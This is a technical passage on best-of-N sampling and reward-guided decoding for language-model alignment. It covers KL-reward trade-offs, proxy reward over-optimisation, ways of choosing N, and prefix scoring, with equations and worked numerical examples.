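Ordinary best-of-N has no λ to adjust, so its distance from the optimum depends on how the rewards are spread. In the earlier picture of replies laid out on a line from worst to best, best-of-N covers the point u with density

$$N u^{N-1} = N e^{(N-1)\log u}$$

The best-of-N distribution is a tilted distribution for a reward of log u and a penalty of 1/(N−1). Best-of-N is therefore exactly optimal if the actual reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for a single draw with no tied rewards, best-of-N matches the optimal distribution exactly only in this case. The reward then has a maximum, and shortfalls below it follow an exponential distribution.

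Real rewards are unlikely to have that shape. If rewards are instead normal with standard deviation 1, tilting raises their average by 1/λ and produces a KL divergence of 1/(2λ²) nats. The largest possible gain at a divergence of D is therefore √(2D), which the table compares with the gain from best-of-N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N gain | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
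| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 3.02 | 94% |

Best-of-N can do much worse than the tilted distribution when the gaps between rewards are uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example of three replies with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239 at a divergence of 0.42 nats. The tilted distribution reaches 0.318 at the same divergence, so best-of-4 gets only two thirds of the possible gain. Best-of-4 uses only the ranking, so it raises the middle reply's probability from 20% to 50%, even though that reply is barely better than the worst one. The tilted distribution leaves the middle reply at about 19% and moves more probability to the best one. Best-of-N matches the tilted distribution once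 N reaches about 50.

If the goal is win rate rather than average reward, these gaps don't matter. The win rate against the reference model is the average position u of the returned reply, so the best possible density is proportional to e^{cu} for some constant c. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* compares this optimum with best-of-N and finds that the gap in win rate is largest at N = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. Best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, and the optimum has 67.6%. At N = 4 the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%, and by N = 16 they are almost identical.

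Like the usual KL formula, this result assumes that no single reply has a noticeable probability, so it suits long replies better than one-word answers. Sriraman and Block similarly distinguish between win rate and average reward. They find that, among procedures that can only sample replies from the reference model and score them, best-of-N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor but statistically suboptimal for average reward.

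### Very long replies

Yang and colleagues study what happens to average reward as replies become very long. They make the strong assumptions that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that a reply's reward is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens.

Under these assumptions, only the share of each token in the reply matters. A reply of m tokens whose shares diverge from the model's usual ones by δ nats has a probability of roughly e^{−mδ}. A batch of N = e^{mδ} replies will therefore probably include replies with divergences up to δ, and few beyond it. Best-of-N picks the highest reward among them, which is the same as maximising reward within a KL limit of δ per token. Yang and colleagues make this argument rigorous and conclude that

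$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{1}{m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi^*\right) = 0$$

Because the theorem divides the divergence by the reply length m, it shows only that the divergence per token goes to zero. The divergence for the whole reply could still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The theorem also requires N to rise exponentially with m. At 0.11 nats per token, a value from one of the paper's examples, N is about 3 for a reply of 10 tokens and about 60,000 for one of 100.

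Their numerical checks are more encouraging for ordinary values of N. When they generated random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution with the same KL limit was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. But rewards drawn at random may be spread more evenly than those of a real reward model.

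Balasundaram and Rameshwar drop the assumption that tokens are independent. They let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and they assume the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent stretches of context. They prove the same limit, again with N = e^{mδ}. A real language model meets the condition on tokens in principle, since its context is limited. The condition on the reward is harder to accept, because such a sum could describe a penalty for repeated phrases but not a judgement of whether a reply's conclusion follows from its opening.

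### Measuring the limit on real models

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by four researchers at Apple, drops these assumptions and estimates the best possible trade-off for actual models. It starts from an exact formula for the gain in average reward under the tilted distribution. Rearranging the definition of that distribution gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z$$

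The next step is to average both sides over replies from the tilted distribution, then over replies from the reference model, and subtract. The log Z terms cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \lambda \left( D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) \right)$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-reply example at λ = 1, its two parts are 0.182 each and the reward rises by 0.364. Earlier work described the reward gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence, either as an experimental pattern or as an upper bound. The Apple researchers say that their formula disproves this scaling. But the √(2D) formula shows that their result agrees with the scaling when rewards are normally distributed, so the square root may still be a good approximation for many reward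 models.

The formula involves the tilted distribution, which nobody can sample directly. The Apple researchers therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{Z}\right)$$

To estimate it for one prompt, they draw n replies from the reference model, score them and weight each by e^{r/λ}. The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. For example, if three replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the plain average is 1 and the weighted average at λ = 1 is 1.58, so the estimated gain is 0.58. The estimated KL divergence is 0.27 nats. Soft best-of-N selects replies with probabilities proportional to the same weights, so the weighted average is its expected reward on that pool.

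They ran experiments on two tasks. For safety, they used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful replies, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and a reward model built from it. For summarisation, they used the TL;DR collection of Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models as both the language model and the reward model. They estimated the limit from 10,000 replies per prompt and ran best-of-N with N from 1 to 10,000.

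They also trained the models with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that change the weights to raise the reward under a KL penalty. Both are sensitive to their settings, so the researchers tried 13 configurations of each on BeaverTails and 15 on TL;DR. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of KL divergence that the estimated limit covers.

| Method | BeaverTails | Share of limit | TL;DR | Share of limit |
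|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

These maxima may occur at different KL divergences. When the researchers plotted reward against KL divergence, best-of-N lay on or near the limit throughout, while both training methods stayed well below it. They left the best PPO run on TL;DR out of the plot because it was too noisy, and the run they plotted instead had a maximum gain of 0.187.

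The near-perfect match at the largest divergences comes partly from the estimation method. The estimated KL divergence measures how unevenly the weights fall on n replies, so it can't exceed log n, which is 9.21 nats for n = 10,000. As λ approaches 0, nearly all the weight falls on the best reply in the pool. The estimated limit is then the reward of the best of 10,000 replies, which is also the reward best-of-N achieves at N = 10,000. A rare reply missing from the pool could raise the true limit without affecting the estimate.

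The match at moderate divergences is better evidence. The estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 replies nearly overlapped over most of the range, so the sample size probably had little effect there. Best-of-N's closeness to the limit also fits the calculation for normally distributed rewards, where it achieved more than 90% of the possible gain.

The researchers' estimate of best-of-N's KL divergence probably doesn't make the method look better than it is. They used the estimator of Beirami and colleagues instead of the formula log N − (N−1)/N. The estimator can give a smaller divergence than the formula, which makes best-of-N look better, but Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. If they are right, best-of-N is at least as close to the limit as the plots show.

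### Cost, KL divergence and the choice of reward

These results measure reward per nat of KL divergence and don't account for computation. When the usual KL formula is accurate, best-of-N needs about e^{D+1} draws per reply to reach a divergence of D nats, or roughly 400 for 5 nats and 8,100 for 8 nats. Once trained, PPO and GRPO models need only one draw per reply, so a developer with many users might reasonably prefer them despite their lower reward at a given divergence.

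*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* avoids generating N replies per prompt at inference by training a model to imitate best-of-N, using the best and worst of each batch as examples. In its experiments, reply length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. A method with the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence might therefore still change the style of replies more than users would like.

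The limit also depends on the reward that defines it. In the Apple experiments, one reward model selected the best-of-N replies, determined the limit and measured the gain. The 98% on BeaverTails is a share of the highest score obtainable from that model, and people didn't judge whether the selected replies were safer. If the reward model overrates some harmful replies, the tilted distribution will favour them, and a procedure that follows the limit closely will return them more often.

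## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Selecting replies by a proxy reward also favors replies that the proxy overrates. Suppose each draw from a language model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a particular bad reply to a prompt. This reply has a gold reward of −5, but the reward model scores it 6. The gold rewards of all other replies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Almost no other reply reaches 6, so best-of-N returns the bad reply whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

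| N | Chance of returning the bad reply | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The gold reward peaks at around N = 50 and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see steady improvement up to N = 1,000. The usual accuracy test would not give much warning either, because this reward model orders 99.8% of random pairs of replies correctly and is wrong only about pairs that include the bad reply.

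Threshold resampling has the same weakness, but its severity depends on the threshold instead of the number of draws. With a threshold of 2, about 4% of the replies that pass are the bad one. At 3 the share is 43%, and at 4 it is 97%, because hardly any honest reply scores that high.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a synthetic gold reward

In 2022 Gao and colleagues set out to measure an effect that researchers had often noticed but not carefully quantified. They describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They used the synthetic gold model described earlier to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They kept a tenth of the labels for testing the proxies, and ran best-of-N on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model.

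They found that a simple curve fitted the average gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the reference model's average reward is set to 0, the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant α is the slope at the start, before errors have had much effect, and β controls how quickly the gains shrink. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero gives the peak:

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

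With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.0, at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. A slightly more robust reward model with β = 0.2 would move the peak to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates, and raise it to 1.25. The best N is therefore much more sensitive to β than the best reward is. Past the peak, the gold reward falls slowly as N increases, because divergence grows with the logarithm of N. With β = 0.25, going from 150 candidates to 60,000 would lower the gold reward from 1.0 to about 0.66.

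Gao and colleagues chose the shape of this curve from experiments with N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then tested it with N up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it held. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, though it comes from one family of models and one set of prompts.

Larger proxy reward models did better. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as the proxies grew. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from 2,000 helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

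The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from best-of-N than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its replies were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same.

Random noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected gold reward of a reply with proxy score s is then

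$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

if both have mean 0. With equal variances, half of every extra point of proxy reward is real. The gains are smaller than they look but never turn negative. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, and think it is mostly that selection reaches replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep favouring length long after extra length has stopped helping.

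The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", scored by a proxy with only 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado; the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with the highest gold score of the three, 0.55.

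Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning against the same proxies. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence both to reach its peak and to pass it, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised. Even at the same divergence, a guided method and best-of-N may have exploited the reward model's errors to very different degrees.

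### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, the gold rewards of all possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of replies and a KL budget of K nats. If a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt, no procedure can raise the average gold reward by more than

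$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The KL part of this bound is the same √(2D) that limited the gain for normally distributed rewards when the reward model was perfect. The data part comes from counting replies. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other reply, so the developer can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log n), and setting n = 2pM gives the data part.

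Extra KL divergence is therefore useful only until K reaches roughly log(pM). In this theory, the best possible gain then levels off because the data can't support more. But the matching guarantee assumes a proxy that makes ideal use of the comparisons. Real reward models don't, so optimizing against them can still lower the gold reward.

Aouad and colleagues drew 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot collection and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then measured the gold reward of best-of-N on 128 new prompts for many values of N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N.

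They then fitted four formulas to the peaks. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for the smallest proxy, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

| Gain grows with | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are less decisive between log M and √(log M). For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. When about a third of the preference labels were flipped, the two formulas fitted the small proxy almost equally well. The abstract's claim of a 97% to 99% fit holds only for labels without noise.

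Adding comparison data has steeply diminishing returns. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%. The experiment also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000 as it added comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts.

The theory is much less useful for picking N, because its two limits are far apart. Its upper limit on useful divergence is about log(pM), but the gain it can guarantee stops growing at a divergence of about log(p√M). With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the first limit corresponds to an N of about 8,000 and the second to an N of about 14. Nobody has measured p for a real model, either.

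### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

Best-of-N achieves close to the best possible trade-off when the reward model is right, but researchers disagree about whether it is still the best use of N samples when it is wrong.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's error by its average squared difference from the gold reward r*, over replies from the reference model:

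$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\right]$$

They compare best-of-N with some better target distribution of replies, and ask how much average gold reward it loses. The answer depends on the coverage C, which is the average, over replies from the target, of how many times likelier the target makes each reply than the reference model does. If the target draws only from a fixed 1% of the reference model's replies, C is 100. When rewards lie between 0 and R and N is large enough relative to C, the loss is at most a constant times

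$$\frac{R\, C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain replies as good as the target's. The second term accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes any reply at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the average squared error over the replies it returns is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N.

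Huang and colleagues prove that, for any N above a small constant, there are problems in which best-of-N's loss grows like ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best N, its loss can shrink only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, these losses would be 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage.

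Their alternative gives reply y the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where β sets how cautious the method is and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With three equally likely replies scoring 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, λ is 0 and the probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. This distribution gives the highest average proxy reward after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference model. (The β here is unrelated to the β in the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues.)

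The chi-squared penalty suits this problem because it limits the harm from squared error. The average error over a procedure's replies is at most about √((1 + χ²) ε²), so a small χ² limits the error. To sample from the distribution, the method first draws N replies and uses them to estimate λ. It then draws replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With the right β, the method's loss matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant, and extra draws can't raise it above its guaranteed bound.

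Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N in March 2026. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They measure the reward model by how often it orders two random replies differently from the gold reward, and success by win rate against the reference model. The loss in win rate compared with the target is then at most a constant times

$$N\, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

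Here ε_pw is the pairwise error. The last term is the share of the target's probability that lies above M times the reference probability, the part a batch of this size is likely to miss. A matching lower bound gives the earlier result that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are compatible because one concerns average reward and the other concerns win rate. In the example with one overrated reply, suppose that reply's gold reward is −500 instead of −5. The pairwise error stays at 0.2% because the reply was already at the bottom of the gold ranking, but the squared error rises from 0.12 to 256.

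| N | Win rate by gold reward | Average gold reward, bad reply worth −5 | Average gold reward, bad reply worth −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.7% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 64 | 92.4% | 1.9 | −28.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | −2.0 | −315 |

At N = 64, best-of-N looks excellent by win rate, because a disastrous reply counts the same as any other loss, but by average reward a 6% chance of disaster outweighs everything else. Sriraman and Block point out that the problems Huang and colleagues construct to make best-of-N fail also rely on rare replies with large reward differences. Such replies barely affect the win rate. When the gold reward takes only two values, such as right and wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N near optimal.

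Sriraman and Block's case for win rate is convincing for everyday helpfulness, where the worst reply is merely unhelpful, but less so for safety, where how bad a reply is can matter more than how often replies lose comparisons.

In both papers' analyses, reward errors do more harm as N grows, so best-of-N needs a limit on the number of candidates even with unlimited computation. The optimality result assumes a well-chosen N, but the best choice depends on errors that the developer doesn't know.

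### Limiting how hard the procedure selects

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to avoid this decline. Their method returns a random reply from the top 1/M of the reference model's distribution, as ranked by the proxy. In practice, the developer draws N replies, ranks them and picks at random from the best N/M, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 160, the pick comes from the top ten. Drawing more replies makes the cutoff more accurate but not stricter, because M stays fixed.

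This is threshold resampling with a separate threshold for each prompt, set so that a fraction 1/M of replies pass. The threshold baseline can therefore be more resistant to reward errors than best-of-N with a very large N, if its threshold isn't too high. Its win rate according to the proxy is 1 − 1/(2M), as in the earlier formula with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block prove that it matches the best-of-N guarantee apart from an error of about 1/N. They also show that the chi-squared method can have an arbitrarily worse win rate.

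The table compares the rules on the original example, where the bad reply is worth −5. Each rule is set to return the bad reply about 5% of the time, and the last three are assumed to have enough draws to follow their ideal distributions.

| Rule | Chance of returning the bad reply | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 4.9% | 1.9 |
| Random reply from the top 2% | 5.0% | 2.1 |
| Chi-squared method, β = 0.1 | 5.1% | 1.5 |
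| Tilted distribution, λ = 1.4 | 5.3% | 0.4 |

The tilted distribution does worst here, although it would be optimal for KL divergence if the proxy were right. Its weights grow exponentially with reward, so one hugely overrated reply becomes much more probable. To keep that reply rare, the developer must also weaken selection among the good replies. The chi-squared method's weights grow only linearly with reward, and the top-2% rule treats all passing replies alike. Soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as the number of draws grows, so it has the same weakness.

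A different error would change the order, so no selection rule is safest against every kind of error. If the bad reply scored just high enough to enter the top 2%, the top-2% rule would still return it 5% of the time, while the chi-squared method would do so about 1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared method on maths and science questions with four reward models. They fixed best-of-N at 8,192 candidates and used the best β they found for their own method. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single reply, for the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

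| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers than a single draw, and the chi-squared method prevented this. With the two largest reward models, there was no clear difference. Across the three sets of questions, the chi-squared method had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

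Comparing a tuned method with best-of-N at a single very large N also favours the tuned method. Sriraman and Block say that when N was tuned too, best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method in either accuracy or the number of samples needed. In these results, the choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. Replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest improved best-of-N by almost 19 points.

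### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This helps if the models make different mistakes. In the running example, suppose three reward models score every ordinary reply correctly. If one gives the bad reply a 6 and the other two give it its true −5, its average score is −1.3, and best-of-N will almost never choose it.

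If two of the three make the same mistake, the average rises to 2.3, about the score of the best ordinary reply in a batch of 64, so the bad reply would win about half the time when it appeared. Taking the lowest score would still reject it. But if all three overrate the reply, neither rule helps, nor would adding more models with the same flaw.

Reward models are likely to share mistakes when they start from the same language model or learn from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If the ensemble uses the lowest score, one model's mistaken low score can rule out an excellent reply. An ensemble of k models also needs k scores for every candidate, which adds to the compute that best-of-N requires.

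### Choosing N from data

The most direct remedy is to keep best-of-N and choose a sensible N, which requires some measurement of the gold reward. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why the proxy reward can't be used to choose N. They stored 512 replies to each of 1,319 GSM8K test problems from three language models and selected among them with an OASST reward model. As N grew, the average proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

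Khalaf and colleagues (2025) proposed hedging, deliberately selecting less hard than the available computation allows. They tune N using both the proxy and true rewards of sampled replies. According to Schweisthal and colleagues, this method needs a true reward for every sampled candidate and doesn't measure its own uncertainty. True rewards are easy to obtain for maths problems with known answers, but a developer who relied on human ratings would have to pay people to rate every candidate.

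Schweisthal and colleagues instead use ordinary logs, which contain one reply per prompt and one observed reward, such as a user's rating. They estimate the reward best-of-N would have received without deploying it, and beyond the logs they need only to draw more replies from the reference model. The main difficulty is that each logged reply is a single draw from the reference model, while best-of-N returns some replies more often and others less often. Correcting for this requires weighting each logged reply by its probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the reference model.

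Computing this ratio directly would require the probability of the whole reply, which many commercial services don't reveal. But the picture of replies laid out on a line gives it from the reply's rank alone. If a fresh draw scores no higher than the logged reply with probability b, and lower with probability a, the weight is

$$w = \frac{b^N - a^N}{b - a}$$

The developer can estimate a and b by drawing a pool of fresh replies, scoring them with the proxy and counting how many fall below the logged reply. The same pool works for every N. For long replies a and b are almost equal, so the weight is close to N b^(N−1). A reply at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.9 when N = 4 but only 0.08 when N = 64, because best-of-64 usually picks a reply with a higher proxy score. A reply at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34 when N = 64.

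The full estimate also uses a second model that predicts the observed reward. For each prompt it adds two parts:

1. The predicted reward of the reply that best-of-N would choose, averaged over batches from the pool.
2. The weight w times the difference between the logged reply's observed and predicted rewards.

Suppose the predicted reward for best-of-4 is 0.7 on some prompt. The logged reply, at the 90th percentile, earned 1, but the model had predicted 0.6. The correction is 2.9 × 0.4, or about 1.2, so the estimate for this prompt is 1.9. A reward between 0 and 1 can't be that high, but the average estimate over many prompts is correct even if the prediction model is poor. A better prediction model makes the corrections smaller and the estimate less noisy.

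The estimates get noisier as N grows because a few logged replies receive most of the weight. Choosing the N with the highest estimate could therefore select a large N whose estimate is high only by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw for every candidate N at once, then chooses the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it recommends N = 1. With enough data, this rule is very unlikely to choose an N that does worse on average than the reference model. They report that the method estimated performance accurately and chose effective values of N in simulations and on GSM8K.

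The guarantee covers average reward over all prompts, so the chosen N may be too large for some prompts and too small for others. Huang and colleagues note that the point where over-optimisation begins may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual prompts. The method can also miss rare disasters. If a reply like the one in the opening example appears once in 1,000 draws, a log of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing none. The fresh pool might contain some, but the method uses only their proxy scores and predicted rewards, and both could be wrong in the same way.

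## How guided decoding works and what it costs beside best-of-N

Best-of-16 generates sixteen replies and discards fifteen. Guided decoding applies a reward while the language model is still writing, to try to use less compute on replies that are going badly.

Guided methods differ mainly in how much text the model generates between uses of the reward. Some score candidates for every token. Others generate several versions of a block of perhaps 20 tokens and keep the best before going on. If the block is as long as the whole reply, blockwise selection is the same as best-of-N, as *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

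### Adding a reward to each token's score

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed one of the simplest token-level rules. (The name is short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search.) At each step the method takes the k most probable next tokens, adds each in turn to the text so far, and scores the extended text with an ordinary reward model. The score of token v combines its log probability with that reward:

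$$s(v) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

The weight w sets how much the reward counts. The greedy version of ARGS picks the token with the highest score, and a random version samples a token using softmax probabilities computed from the scores. Khanov and colleagues mostly used k = 10 and w = 1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the calculation for one step with k = 3 and w = 1.5.

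| Token | Probability | Log probability | Reward of extended text | Score | Chance in the random version (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.21 | 28% |
| B | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 47% |
| C | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.3 | −0.35 | 25% |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose A, but ARGS chooses B. ARGS would also choose A if w were below 0.87, and it would choose C, the least probable of the three, if w were above 3.7. It can't choose a token outside the top k at any weight.

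At a temperature of 1, the random version of ARGS multiplies each token's probability by e^{wr} and rescales. The tilted distribution has the same form, but its r is the reward of the finished reply. ARGS scores the unfinished reply at every token, so it can come close to the tilted distribution only if those scores predict the finished reply's reward.

### What a reward model makes of a fragment

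Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished replies can give unfinished ones any scores. The training loss depends only on the scores of finished replies, so every set of scores for unfinished replies fits the training data equally well.

Their extreme example is a reward model that gives 0 to every unfinished reply and the right score to every finished one. Best-of-N would work perfectly with this model. ARGS would add the same amount to every candidate until the last token, so almost the whole reply would be unguided.

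Real reward models don't behave this badly, because they start from language models and can apply some of what they have learned to unfinished text. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) compared replies to a request for help robbing someone's bank account. One that began by calling hacking illegal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when finished. Another, which began to explain what hackers do, scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Across 1,000 replies to one prompt, the scores after 256 tokens correlated substantially with the final scores. But 256 tokens is longer than many complete replies, so this is weak evidence that a reward model can rank two single tokens.

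It also isn't obvious what the right score for a fragment is. Suppose every reply starting with token A earns a reward of 1, while replies starting with token B earn 0 half the time and 2 the other half.

| Score for the fragment | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Average final reward | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the average of e^r | 1 | 1.43 |
| Best possible final reward | 1 | 2 |

Adding the score in the middle row to the log probability at every step would reproduce the tilted distribution with λ = 1 exactly, but computing that score requires the same impossible sum over continuations as the tilted distribution. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the score in the bottom row, the reward of the best completion. This would give B a score of 2 even if only one continuation in a million had that reward, which is far too optimistic unless later steps can find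 that continuation.

### Training a model to score prefixes

The usual answer to the fragment problem is to train a separate model, a prefix scorer, on unfinished text. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, start from texts with a known rating between 0 and 1, such as how toxic people found a comment. They train a small model to predict that final rating from every prefix of the text. If ρ_t is the prediction after t tokens, ρ is the true rating and l is the length, the training penalty is

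$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(\rho_t - \rho)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

In a four-token text, the predictions are weighted 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Early mistakes therefore count for less, which seems reasonable because the first word of a comment rarely shows whether the comment is toxic.

During generation, reward-augmented decoding multiplies the probability of each of the top k tokens by e^{βρ}, where ρ is the predicted reward for that token, and then rescales the probabilities. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, the method can change the odds between two of these tokens by a factor of at most e^β, or about 20 when β = 3.

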